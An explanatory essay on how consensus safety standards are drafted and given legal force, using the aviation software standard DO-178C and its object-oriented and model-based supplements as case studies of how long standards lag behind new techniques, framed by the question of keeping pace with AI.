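# Can consensus safety standards keep pace with AI capabilities?

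## How consensus standards are made and how regulators use them

A consensus standard is a technical document agreed by a committee through negotiation and published by a recognised organisation for anyone to use. Such standards specify the dimensions of freight containers, how electrical appliances are tested and how engineers show that airliner software is safe. Publishers include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work worldwide; their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC; and RTCA, an American aviation body. Following a standard is voluntary in principle, but legislators often write a broad duty into law, such as a duty to make a product safe, and rely on a standard to specify what engineers must do.

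That arrangement works when a technology changes slowly enough for a committee to keep up. AI strains it because developers release new models every few months, while a standard usually takes years, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem several times, when aircraft makers wanted to use programming techniques and processors that the existing software standard did not address.

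### What consensus requires

ISO's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), better known as ISO/IEC Guide 2, gives the usual definitions. ISO last reviewed it in 2024 and left it unchanged. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body", as quoted by HL7 UK, an organisation for health-data standards, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A company's internal safety policy, however good, is not a standard in this sense because it is neither established by consensus nor approved by a recognised body.

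Consensus means general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, and the committee has tried to hear everyone and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity, under a note to the definition.

Under the working rules in the July 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a lone objector has little power. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone voiced it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the concerned interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, whose interests are "concerned" and whether the objection meets the test. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right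 to veto", so the leadership can record the objection and carry on, though the objectors can appeal. If the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote may be enough.

ISO and IEC committees can move forward without unanimous agreement, contrary to a common belief. Their procedure is slow because every comment needs a response and every new draft needs another round of consultation. A chair who expects a formal vote also has good reason to spend months winning over a large minority.

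### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. Those that take an active part in a given committee are its P-members (participating members), and those that only follow the work are O-members (observers). The drafting itself falls to working groups of experts, most of whom the national bodies nominate. Under the 2026 Directives a document passes through these stages:

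| Stage | Text | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or first ideas | Lapses after 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
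| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks for comments, 16 at most | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week vote | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | 6 weeks | Correction of remaining errors |

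A committee can register a subject that is still changing as a preliminary work item, a stage that exists partly for emerging technologies too immature for target dates. ISO used to let items stay at this stage for three years. The subject becomes a project only after someone formally proposes it and the committee approves the proposal. Approval requires a majority in favour, and some of the members voting yes must also name experts who will do the work. At least five must do so in a committee with 17 or more P-members, and at least four in a smaller one. A national body that votes no must give its reasons, or its vote does not count.

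The experts then write working drafts until they agree. National bodies are supposed to raise their technical objections at the next stage, the committee draft. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks, the committee must respond to every one, and further drafts follow until the chair sees consensus or the committee gives up. No rule limits the number of rounds. The chair may skip the committee draft stage if the working group already agrees.

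The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies, including those that do not sit on the committee, so the vote has two thresholds, one for P-members and one for all voting members. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. A draft that passes goes straight to publication if it needs no technical changes. Otherwise, it goes to either the final vote or a second enquiry lasting eight weeks. The technical content is fixed by the final vote, so members can only approve or reject it. A draft that fails at enquiry can go back for more work, continue as a lesser type of document, or be dropped.

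The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, including the vote on the proposal, which takes place before the project formally exists. Most of the time on a three-year project therefore goes to drafting, answering comments and waiting for meetings. Shorter ballots would help a little, but they could not cut a three-year process to one year.

### Deadlines, shorter routes and review

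Until October 2026, a committee had to choose one of three tracks for each ISO project, which under ISO/IEC (2024) allowed 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication. The enquiry draft was due twelve months before the end of the track, so a committee on the 18-month track had six months to write it. ISO could grant one extension of up to nine months. If the committee missed a limit and had taken no other decision, ISO cancelled the project automatically. A committee on the 18-month track that delivered its text within 16 months got priority treatment, which cut the processing time before publication by about a third.

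In a circular of 1 May 2026, ISO (2026) announced that a single limit would replace the three tracks from 5 October. Every project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months, and a full standard can get one extension of up to twelve months. The new timeline is stricter in some ways, as ISO says, but looser in others. ISO now automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit, or the approval stage by the limit. But the limit now covers only the time to approval, rather than to publication, and the maximum extension is three months longer than before. ISO has also dropped the 18-month track and its reward. Committees still have to set target dates that reflect the shortest possible development time, though missing one does not by itself end a project.

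A document can meet every deadline and still take six years to reach the final vote, with two years as a preliminary item, three as a project and one more by extension. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count toward these limits. The same rules apply to AI standards, because the new edition replaced a separate supplement for JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee whose subcommittee SC 42 writes those standards.

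A technical specification is one of the quicker alternatives to a full standard, and it suits a subject still under development. It skips the enquiry stage and needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members in one eight-week ballot. Like a full standard, it can contain requirements. Two technical specifications may even offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard, so the format makes sense for a field where experts disagree about method.

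A publicly available specification, which is meant to meet an urgent market need, is even easier to approve. It needs only a simple majority, and the eight-week ballot is the only compulsory stage. But it can last six years at most, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

The third shortcut is for documents that already exist. Under the old fast-track procedure, a text from outside the committee could enter directly at the enquiry stage. The adoption process that replaced it in October 2026 starts with a four-week vote on whether to consider the document, which needs two-thirds of the P-members voting, and then goes to the usual twelve-week enquiry. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends or the document moves to the ordinary development process. An outside text must therefore be nearly finished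 and nearly uncontroversial when it is submitted, which means another organisation has already spent the time drafting it.

Until May 2027, ISO's rules require a systematic review of each published International Standard at least every five years, and of either kind of specification at least every three. National bodies have 20 weeks to respond, and a simple majority of P-members normally decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the document. A revision is a new project and goes through the same drafting and voting stages. From May 2027, each committee will instead set a stability date, the year until which users can expect the text to stay the same. The maximum period is five years for a first edition and twelve years after each confirmation.

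A committee can start revising a standard before its five-year review, and should if the subject is changing quickly. If it waits for the review and then takes the full 36 months allowed for a revision, at least eight years will pass between editions. It can't use a correction to update outdated information in the meantime, because ISO/IEC allow corrections only for errors and ambiguities. A formal amendment can change the content, but it goes through the same drafting and voting stages as a revision.

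### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Publication by ISO does not make a standard legally binding. The most direct way to make it binding is to require compliance with it in a law or regulation. If the law cites a dated edition, a new edition does not change the legal requirement until the lawmaker amends the text. An undated reference applies to whichever edition is current, which keeps the law up to date but also lets a committee of experts change legal duties without a vote in parliament. Trade law gives governments a further reason to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade grants these standards a special status, and a government that departs from a relevant one may have to justify doing so.

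EU product law usually keeps standards voluntary. The European Commission asks CEN or CENELEC to write a standard and, if the result is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers can comply in other ways, but then they have to make the whole case for compliance themselves. The AI Act relies on this mechanism, and its weakness is that if a standard is late, the legal duty can take effect before companies have this easier way of meeting it.

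In certification, an outside auditor checks a product or an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. Some laws require a certificate, as do many customers' contracts. But a certificate can show only that the standard's requirements were met. A management-system standard, for example, specifies how an organisation must run a process but not what result its product must achieve, so a certificate against it is weak evidence that the product is safe.

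In aviation, the regulator announces that it will accept a standard as one way of showing compliance with its rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in advisory circulars. Its circular on software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is not mandatory, but a company that chooses this path must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant may propose an alternative if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that particular product. Few companies will want to argue that case for every product when an accepted method is available, so a voluntary standard becomes the normal way to get an aircraft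 approved.

### Aircraft software and DO-178

RTCA publishes the standard, DO-178, in the United States, and its European partner EUROCAE publishes the equivalent text as ED-12. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators all help write it. DO-178 covers the process of making software: planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the certifying authority. For each of these, it sets objectives and describes activities that can meet them and evidence that shows they have been met. One objective is that developers can trace source code back to the requirements it implements. The underlying assumption is that nobody can test a complex program in every situation it will encounter, so confidence has to come partly from how carefully people built and checked it.

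DO-178 sets more objectives for software whose failure would have more severe effects. Engineers first analyse the aircraft system and classify its possible failures by severity, which determines the software's level. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, Level B where it would be hazardous, Level C where it would be major and Level D where it would be minor. Level E covers software with no effect on safety, and no objectives apply to it.

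DO-178B dates from 1992. RTCA issued DO-178C, dated 13 December 2011, with four companion documents. One covers the qualification of software tools. The other three are supplements that each adapt the objectives to one technique, namely model-based development, object-oriented technology, or formal methods (using mathematical proof to check a program). Developers apply a supplement together with DO-178C, and a project that combines techniques needs more than one.

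After RTCA published version C, the FAA still had to accept it as a means of compliance, which it did on 19 July 2013 in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). EASA was working on the same change by March of that year, when its *CRD to NPA 2012-11* (2013) addressed comments on the proposed move from version B to version C. The two regulators then spent two years aligning their guidance, as Aviation Today (2017) reported, and issued matching documents in July and October 2017.

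Even under the 2017 circular, a company with established DO-178B processes may still use them for new software. The processes must have no known deficiencies and no significant changes, and they must already have produced software of at least the same level for a certified product. A company that uses this option may not declare that its software satisfies DO-178C. If it uses one of the three newer techniques, the FAA must also have found its processes for that technique acceptable on an earlier certified project, and the company should have developed them under guidance specific to the technique, such as an issue paper.

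The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to settle a question that the rules leave open on a particular project. The agency once handled such questions orally and by letter, and many were discovered, still unresolved, only late in a programme. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014) sets out the procedure that replaced this practice. The most common type of issue paper defines a method of compliance for an unusual design feature, and the FAA recommends the format for novel or controversial technical questions. The two sides must close the paper before the FAA issues the certificate. If the airworthiness regulations don't cover a design feature because nobody foresaw it when the agency wrote them, the issue paper becomes the draft of a special condition, a binding requirement for that project alone. The FAA publishes the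 special condition for comment as a proposed rule. EASA's counterpart to the issue paper is the certification review item.

These papers work rather like case law. When the FAA has used the same paper on many projects, it takes this as a sign that the policy is mature enough for general guidance. A technique can therefore be used on certified aircraft, under real scrutiny, for years before it appears in any standard. The process is quick because it needs no international ballot, but it is laborious because each applicant has to repeat it. It is also rather closed, since a paper may contain proprietary information and a competitor may never learn what the regulator accepted.

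### Measuring the lag

Five dates mark a technique's progress from novelty to settled rule: the start of ordinary commercial use, the first written concern from a safety authority, the first interim guidance, the final standard or guidance, and official recognition by the regulator. Interim guidance includes issue papers, position papers and handbooks. Lag is the time from the first written concern to the final standard or guidance.

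Other starting points give very different answers. Suppose programmers take up a technique in 1990, a regulator first writes about its risks in 1998, a committee opens a project in 2004 and the standard appears in 2008. The delay is eighteen years from commercial use, ten from the written concern and four from the start of the project. Counting from commercial use would mean blaming the committee for years in which perhaps nobody wanted to put the technique in an aircraft. ISO counts its own deadlines from the start of the project, but this leaves out all the time during which people knew of the problem and no one had yet proposed a standard. The written concern is the fairest starting point for measuring how long the system took to respond, because it marks when a responsible authority had noticed that the existing rules might not be enough.

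Measuring lag from a regulator's first public concern can understate it. If the regulator is slow to notice a problem, the measured lag looks short. Early concerns may also be recorded in issue papers that outsiders cannot read, so the true first date can be earlier than the first public one. Lags measured this way are best read as minimums and checked against the date of commercial use.

The end date used to measure a lag also has to be chosen carefully. The supplements to DO-178C were final in December 2011, and the FAA first recognized version C nineteen months later. Using the FAA's 2017 circular as the date of recognition would put it four years too late. The nineteen years between versions B and C count as a lag only if someone already needed version C in 1992.

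A single figure for lag also doesn't show what engineers had to work with in the meantime. Over a ten-year lag, engineers who get usable interim guidance from a regulator after the second year are in a different position from those who get none. The date of the first interim guidance distinguishes these cases.

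## Object-oriented programming in aircraft software

When RTCA published DO-178B in December 1992, aviation programmers mostly wrote structured programs, which divide a task into functions and call them in a set order. Object-oriented programming instead divides a program into objects, each of which combines data with the code that works on it. It spread through the rest of the software industry during the 1990s, and by the end of the decade aircraft suppliers were considering it too. DO-178B did not forbid it, but several of the standard's objectives proved hard to apply to it. RTCA did not publish its supplement on the subject, DO-332, until 13 December 2011.

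### A call that can reach several pieces of code

Electronic Design's *Object Orientation in Embedded Critical Systems* (2012) uses aircraft sensors as its example. A programmer writes a class called Sensor, a template for the data every sensor holds and the operations, or methods, it can perform. One method is Calibrate, which makes the sensor's readings meaningful. The programmer then writes subclasses for speed, temperature and pressure sensors. A subclass inherits everything in its parent class, so the programmer writes the shared parts only once. It can also override a method, replacing the parent's version with its own. A pressure sensor needs different calibration steps from a temperature sensor, so each subclass overrides Calibrate.

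Before take-off, the program works through a list of the sensors on board:

```
for each sensor P in the list:
    P.Calibrate
if the warning light is red:
    hold the aircraft
otherwise:
    signal that it can take off
```

The variable P has the type Sensor, but the object it holds may belong to any of the subclasses. Each time the program reaches the call, it checks the object's class and runs that class's version of Calibrate. This technique, called dynamic dispatch, lets programmers add a new kind of sensor without changing the loop, but someone reading the loop can't tell which code will run.

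In *Object-oriented technology (OOT) in civil aviation projects* (1999), Leanna Rierson, a software specialist at the FAA, described how object-oriented programming affects DO-178B's objectives. She thought the technique was compatible with the standard, but only if developers dealt with some significant problems.

Object-oriented programming complicates traceability, the link between each requirement and the code that implements it. Engineers usually write requirements as functions, such as "calibrate all sensors before take-off". In an object-oriented program, the code for that function sits partly in a loop over the sensors, partly in the parent class and partly in every subclass. An engineer who recasts functions as objects will probably lose most of the required traceability, according to EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011). Multiple inheritance, where a class has more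 than one parent, makes the links even harder to follow.

Test coverage is also harder to measure. DO-178B requires tests that exercise every statement in software at Levels A to C, and every decision at Levels A and B. Level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The call to Calibrate can run any of four versions, counting the default one in Sensor, although the statement contains no visible decision. If the choice of version counts as part of Calibrate, a program with 25 of these calls needs at least 4 tests to cover it. If the choice counts as part of each call, the same program needs at least 100. Electronic Design calls the first approach optimistic testing and the second pessimistic testing. Optimistic testing is too weak for safety work, because a version of Calibrate can behave well in one place and badly in another where the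 caller expects something different. Pessimistic testing can cost more than a project can afford.

Unused code is another problem. Suppose every sensor on the aircraft overrides Calibrate, so the default version in Sensor never runs. DO-178B distinguishes dead code, which cannot run because of a design error and traces to no requirement, from deactivated code, which the designers deliberately left unused or enabled only in some configurations. Developers must remove dead code, but they may keep deactivated code if they can show that it isn't dead. The default Calibrate could be either, depending on what the designers intended. This question often comes up with libraries of reusable classes, because a project rarely needs everything in a library.

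Finally, a program that creates objects as it runs has to allocate memory for them, which gradually breaks the free memory into small pieces. The usual remedy is to reorganise the memory from time to time, but this makes running times unpredictable. Aircraft developers have to show that the software fits in the available memory and finishes its work on time. Rierson suggested creating all objects at start-up and not adding or deleting any afterwards. This makes memory use predictable but gives up some of the flexibility that attracts programmers to objects.

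### Collecting the problems

Rierson wrote as an individual, and her paper carried a note that it was not the FAA's official position. The authorities first raised concerns in writing as a group in January 2000, when the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) issued a position paper, CAST-4, under the same title. Rierson chaired CAST, an international group of regulators that first met in 1990 to comment on the draft of DO-178B. Its papers were "neither policy nor guidance documents", according to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*. CAST-8, on the C++ programming language, followed in January 2002.

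Others had seen the problem earlier. Rierson drew several of her points from a 1993 workshop paper by Barbara Cuthill on C++ in safety-critical systems, and David Binkley of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for safer C++ in 1996. Aviation regulators may have had little reason to act at the time, because few suppliers were proposing such software for aircraft.

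Industry started working on the problem at about the same time as the regulators. Boeing, Honeywell, Goodrich and Rockwell Collins wrote a certification guide through a research consortium, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, and had a version ready by October 2001. *Considering Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Applications*, a 2003 paper by Hayhurst and Holloway of NASA, recounts that people from the project joined the FAA and NASA in a committee in 2001 to extend the guide for the whole aviation software community.

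The committee opened a website on 14 September 2001 and emailed more than 900 people to ask for their concerns. By mid-2003 it had collected 96 concerns. It sorted most of them into eight topics, including multiple inheritance and reuse, and drafted a paper on each. After a public workshop in April 2002, it combined the drafts into a handbook and added a chapter on traceability. Participants discussed the handbook at a second workshop in March 2003.

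Some participants at the second workshop considered DO-178B sufficient without a handbook and wondered whether every programming method would now need one. Others, including some regulators, wanted the extra clarification. Some also doubted that object-oriented programming suited safety-critical work at all. Nancy Leveson had argued in an online discussion in 2002 that engineers find it more natural to break a control system down by function, and that the resulting design is easier to review and analyse. There was too little evidence to settle the question. Hayhurst and Holloway found few studies that compared object orientation with structured programming, and in one of those, from 1994, novices found structured methods easier to apply.

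The FAA published the handbook in fiscal year 2004. By then, more and more developers were using or considering object-oriented programming in aviation, as AEA, a trade association for avionics firms, told its members in 2005. FAA's *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), the volume for certification staff, offers a checklist for reviewing a project and advice on when it may need an issue paper. A companion volume, FAA's *Best Practices* (2004), covers inheritance, dispatch and coverage. The January 2004 drafts of both carry a notice that the handbook is neither FAA policy nor an endorsement of object-oriented programming. Four years after CAST-4, developers therefore had practical advice but no assurance that a regulator would accept software that followed it.

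### What projects did in the meantime

Hayhurst and Holloway reported in 2003 that few civil aviation projects had used object-oriented programming, especially in airborne systems, because of safety concerns, uncertainty about certification and the industry's general conservatism. Any object-oriented project that sought approval had to answer the regulators' concerns in issue papers.

By 1999 a few aviation products contained C++, mostly in less critical systems. Their developers banned the built-in commands for creating and deleting objects, and found that the language's standard libraries needed extensive testing to understand how they behaved. Rierson recommended that other projects also restrict the language, for instance by avoiding multiple inheritance and minimizing dynamic dispatch.

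In a 1998 online discussion that Rierson quoted, Peter Fenelon objected that removing the unsafe features of C++ left hardly more than the older language C. Jim Jaskol replied, in effect, that the language was still worth having because its tools and the experience of its many users could make systems safer. Both points seem fair. A restricted C++ was easier to certify, but it gave suppliers less of the reuse that made objects attractive.

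European regulators were still writing interim guidance when the new standard, DO-332, was almost finished. In February 2011, EASA proposed a memorandum with 17 items for object-oriented projects to address under DO-178B, including a strategy for structural coverage, a demonstration of worst-case processor load and memory use, and the treatment of deactivated code. EASA issued the memorandum that August, four months before DO-332 was released, and published a second issue, *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), in October 2013 for projects using DO-178C.

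A supplier who found all this too burdensome could usually write the same software in the older style. The delay therefore probably hurt the industry's efficiency more than its safety, and even the loss of efficiency is uncertain, because there was little evidence for the savings that supporters of object-oriented programming promised.

### Seven years of drafting

While the handbook was being prepared, no open committee could change DO-178B. An earlier RTCA committee, with Rierson as editorial leader, had only clarified the standard and published its final report in October 2001. In 2004 the FAA and EASA both wanted a full revision, partly because of object orientation but also for several other reasons. RTCA and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in early 2005, and it held its first full meeting in London that year.

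Mike Elliott, who worked at Boeing, gave an insider's account of the subgroup on object orientation in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), referring to its members as "we". The subgroup was supposed to correct and expand the 2004 handbook, but the plan led to serious disagreement, and two years later the group had made little progress. At a meeting in Vienna, the committee brought in new people, rethought what a supplement should be and abandoned the handbook.

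The subgroup then needed a new foundation. Three compiler specialists proposed type theory, which treats a type as the set of values a program may legally assign to an object. The subgroup adopted it and changed its terminology to match. It also needed facts about verifying object-oriented software that nobody yet had. The FAA was paying for a three-year study of the subject, but the final report, on structural coverage, came out only in 2007.

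The committee passed the object-oriented supplement in Paris on 29 October 2009, except for a glossary and the frequently asked questions. It approved the questions the following June. A meeting in Long Beach in November 2010 was meant to complete all of DO-178C, but the model-based supplement still had problems and some members were attacking the object-oriented one again. Elliott remarked that the meaning of "consensus" changes as an effort grows longer. RTCA published DO-178C and its supplements together, more than two years after the Paris vote, so the rest of the package at least partly delayed the object-oriented text.

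### Local type consistency

DO-332's main addition is based on a principle that the computer scientist Barbara Liskov stated in 1987, five years before DO-178B was published. If something is provably true of every object of a parent class, it should also be true of every object of a subclass. A program can then use a subclass object wherever it expects a parent-class object.

To apply the principle, developers write a contract for each method. The precondition is what must be true before the call, and the postcondition is what the method guarantees afterwards. An overriding method may not demand more than its parent's version, and it may not guarantee less. The contract for Calibrate in the Sensor class could look like this:

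- **Precondition:** the sensor has been initialised.
- **Postcondition:** the sensor is ready to give readings, or the warning light is red.

Suppose the pressure sensor's version also requires the aircraft doors to be closed. That is a stronger precondition, so it breaks the rule. The loop doesn't check the doors because Sensor's contract doesn't include that condition, so calibration may fail.

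Weakening the postcondition is worse. Suppose the pressure sensor reports a failed calibration as a message on a monitor and leaves the warning light off. The loop checks only the light, so it clears the aircraft for take-off with an uncalibrated sensor. The pressure sensor may turn the light red and also display the message, because a subclass is allowed to guarantee more than its parent.

A violation can also crash the program. Elliott's example is a speed controller whose adjustSpeed method guarantees a speed above zero after the caller asks for an increase. A subclass that manages speed in another way leaves the method empty. The speed stays at zero, and the program later divides by zero when it calculates travel time from distance and speed.

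Checking every method of every subclass against all its ancestors would take a great deal of work, much of it on substitutions that never happen in the program. The committee thought it too restrictive to require this. DO-332 instead requires local type consistency, so developers need to check only the substitutions that can occur at the calls the program makes.

The difference becomes clear if the temperature sensor's version of Calibrate must also turn a signal green when calibration succeeds. One supplier then writes a subclass of the temperature sensor that meets Sensor's contract but never turns the signal green. The aircraft's list contains only basic sensors and this supplier's model, and only the loop calls Calibrate.

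| Substitution | Contract kept? | Can it occur in this program? | What local type consistency requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor for basic sensor | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Supplier's model for basic sensor | Yes | Yes | Evidence that the contract holds |
| Supplier's model for temperature sensor | No | No | Nothing |

The full set of classes fails Liskov's test because of the last row, but the program passes the local test. Developers can supply the evidence by running the parent's requirements-based tests on objects of the subclass. Or they can prove that the parent's precondition implies the subclass's, and that the subclass's postcondition implies the parent's. If a substitution fails, DO-332 doesn't rule out the design, but developers have to use pessimistic testing, which means testing every version at every call.

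The result holds only for this program. If an engineer later adds an ordinary temperature sensor to the list, the failing pair can occur at the same call, and the developers have to deal with it. Checking local type consistency takes less work than checking the whole hierarchy, but a change to one part of a program can mean that other parts need to be checked again.

The supplement also covers other features that had troubled certifiers. In the nearly finished version that Elliott described, a program that automatically reclaims unused memory had to monitor how much memory was free and give notice when it was running low. The drafters also wanted to make ready-made libraries easier to use. Elliott's example was a library component with a method that is never called. DO-178B treated that method as dead code, although nothing was wrong with it.

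### How long it took

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | During the 1990s |
| First written concern from safety authorities | January 2000, CAST-4 |
| Interim guidance | CAST-4 itself, then the 2004 handbook |
| Final guidance | 13 December 2011, DO-332 |
| Official recognition | 19 July 2013 in the United States, 12 September 2013 in Europe |

The lag was eleven years and eleven months. It would be only a few months longer if counted from Rierson's paper, and about eighteen years if counted from Cuthill's. The European edition of the supplement followed in January 2012 (EUROCAE, 2012). When the FAA recognised DO-178C in 2013, it told applicants to meet the objectives in DO-332 as well wherever the supplement applied. The European date comes from EASA's *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013).

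Gathering and sorting the problems took about four years, from CAST-4 to the handbook. The wait for a revision to open lasted at most about a year, if it began in 2004, when the FAA and EASA wanted a revision. Drafting took nearly seven years. The line between gathering and waiting is debatable, since a supplier who already understood the problems in 2000 had no committee to take them to for five years.

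Even so, the drafting took longest, and the voting rules explain little of that time. The subgroup spent about two years trying to build on a handbook it later dropped, and more than two years passed between the vote on the supplement and its publication. The committee did not have to wait for the central idea, because Liskov's principle was already eighteen years old when the committee first met. An earlier start might have helped, but only if the members had agreed sooner on what kind of document they were writing.

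### The general safety standard

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, covers industrial machinery and many other uses outside aviation. The first edition of Part 7, which describes safety techniques, was published in Europe as CENELEC's *EN 61508-7* (2001) and had no annex on object orientation. The second edition, published a year before DO-332, added one, Annex G, which IEC (2010) labelled informative, meaning that it contains advice rather than requirements. But the 2010 edition of Part 3 included a note, reproduced in the QP/C manual (*QP/C 8.1.3*), warning that there was "still debate" about whether object-oriented development suited safety-related systems at all.

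Detailed guidance took much longer. A draft was out for comment by 2021, when the German standards body published it as DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2021). The final version, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is a 52-page technical report that supplements the standard without changing its requirements. It acknowledges that several statements in Part 3 seem to exclude object-oriented languages and proposes ways to justify using them. One of its strongest recommendations, at all four levels of rigour, is that a subclass should not strengthen the preconditions or weaken the postconditions of its parent. Aviation had adopted the same rule, in its local form, more than thirteen years earlier.

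## Model-based development in aircraft and car software

In model-based development, engineers draw a control function as a diagram that a computer can run. They simulate and correct the diagram on an ordinary computer, and then a program called a code generator turns it into source code. The method appeals to aircraft makers because written descriptions are easy to misread, and mistakes in them often surface only when engineers test the finished software. Checking is already the largest expense. For the most critical software, it can take up to 80% of the development budget, according to *SCADE Suite with DO-178C Objectives*, a handbook from Ansys, which sells the modelling tool SCADE.

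RTCA published DO-331, its supplement on model-based development, on 13 December 2011, the same day as its supplement on object-oriented software. By then Airbus had relied on models for decades.

### From a written requirement to code

Take a controller that warms an aircraft cabin by opening a hot-air valve. The written requirement could be:

> The controller shall bring the cabin to the selected temperature and hold it there. The valve command shall stay between 0 and 100%.

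An engineer turns this into connected blocks. One block subtracts the measured temperature from the selected one to get the error, e. Another keeps a running sum, s, so that a small error that persists gradually moves the valve. A third combines the two into the valve command, u, and limits the result. If the controller runs once a second, the diagram amounts to three equations:

- e = selected − measured
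- s = previous s + 0.5 × e
- u = 4 × e + s, but never below 0 or above 100

Suppose the selected temperature is 22°C, the cabin is at 20°C and s is 40. Then e is 2, s becomes 41 and the valve opens to 49%.

The engineer now connects the diagram to a simulated cabin and tries a cold morning, with the cabin at 2°C. The valve opens fully, as it should, but s keeps growing by about 10 a second. If the cabin has barely warmed after a minute, s has reached about 640. Even with the cabin eight degrees too hot, the valve would then take about two minutes to start closing. The engineer adds a rule that freezes s while the valve is at either limit, runs the simulation again and generates the code:

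```
void valve_step(float selected, float measured) {
    float e = selected - measured;
    if (u > 0 && u < 100)        /* u still holds the last command */
        s = s + 0.5 * e;
    u = limit(4 * e + s, 0, 100);
}
```

The program keeps s and u in memory between calls. Code generated from SCADE has the same form. A single function runs every cycle and computes the outputs and a new state from the inputs and the stored state (Collège de France lecture slides, 2013).

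The engineer found the fault before any code was written. But the rule that fixed it appears only in the model, not in the written requirement.

### Requirement or design

DO-178B assumes two levels of description between the aircraft system and the code. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and the design, which consists of low-level requirements and the software architecture, states how. Reviewers compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements, the design with the high-level requirements, and the code with the design, and they can catch errors at each step.

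The valve model could be either a requirement or a design. If it is a requirement, the team must check it against the system requirements and still produce a design. If it is a design, the team must write separate high-level requirements above it and derive tests from those. A team that counts the model as both has one less document to write, but it no longer checks the model against separate high-level requirements. If the engineer typed 0.5 where the cabin needed 0.05, tests derived from the model would use the same wrong number, and the software would pass.

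CAST, the regulators' group that had written about object orientation, addressed merged requirement levels in CAST-15, a position paper of February 2003. The Knowledge (XXG) article *CAST-15* links the concern to modelling tools, which could eliminate whole levels of certification evidence. DO-178B did not address the issue directly, as EASA acknowledged in the interim guidance it proposed in February 2011. Under EASA's proposal, any model that contained design detail was a design, whatever the applicant called it, and the requirements above it had to be written in a different way from the model.

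EASA allowed the model to replace both levels of software description, as long as there were system-level requirements above it. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, objected that EASA advised against merging the levels elsewhere in the same document, and that renaming them should not be a way to avoid that advice. In its published replies to comments, EASA rejected the objection because the specific checks applicants would have to do on the model would give similar assurance.

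DO-331 settles the matter by defining two kinds of model. A specification model expresses high-level requirements and leaves out internal data structures, data flow and control flow. A design model contains those details, along with the algorithms. The Model Based Aviation Consortium (2024), a Japanese industry group, explains in its guide that any model from which a tool generates source code is a design model. The valve model is therefore a design model, and the two written sentences above it are the high-level requirements. Reviewers must compare the model with those requirements, and the freezing rule must go to the safety engineers as a derived requirement, meaning one that the developers added themselves.

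### Credit for simulation

An applicant gets credit for an activity when the regulator accepts it as evidence that an objective has been met. Under DO-331, applicants can get credit for simulation that supports or replaces a review of the model, and for simulation that replaces some testing of the finished program.

EASA's interim guidance had already identified the limits of simulation. Running the valve model against its written requirements can show that the design meets them and that the algorithm is accurate. It can't show that the program fits the aircraft's computer. It also can't show that the program matches the model, because a model cannot be used to verify itself. Engineers still have to load the final code into the real hardware and test it there. QinetiQ wanted EASA to allow no simulation credit for aspects that depend on the hardware, and mentioned "similar problems" in the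 draft of DO-331. EASA refused and said its text on the hardware concerned how far engineers could trust the simulation environment.

The regulators were not satisfied with the final text either. When the FAA recognised DO-331 in 2013, it required applicants who combined simulation with reviews or testing to show that the combination would detect every error the reviews or testing could have detected alone. This is hard to prove because it concerns errors nobody has yet found. EASA copied the condition into a memorandum that October and wrote that DO-178C and its supplements gave insufficient guidance on simulation credit. In 2017 the FAA restated its position on simulation and reviews in more practical terms, requiring applicants to list the objectives that simulation would meet and justify in detail how it would fully meet each one.

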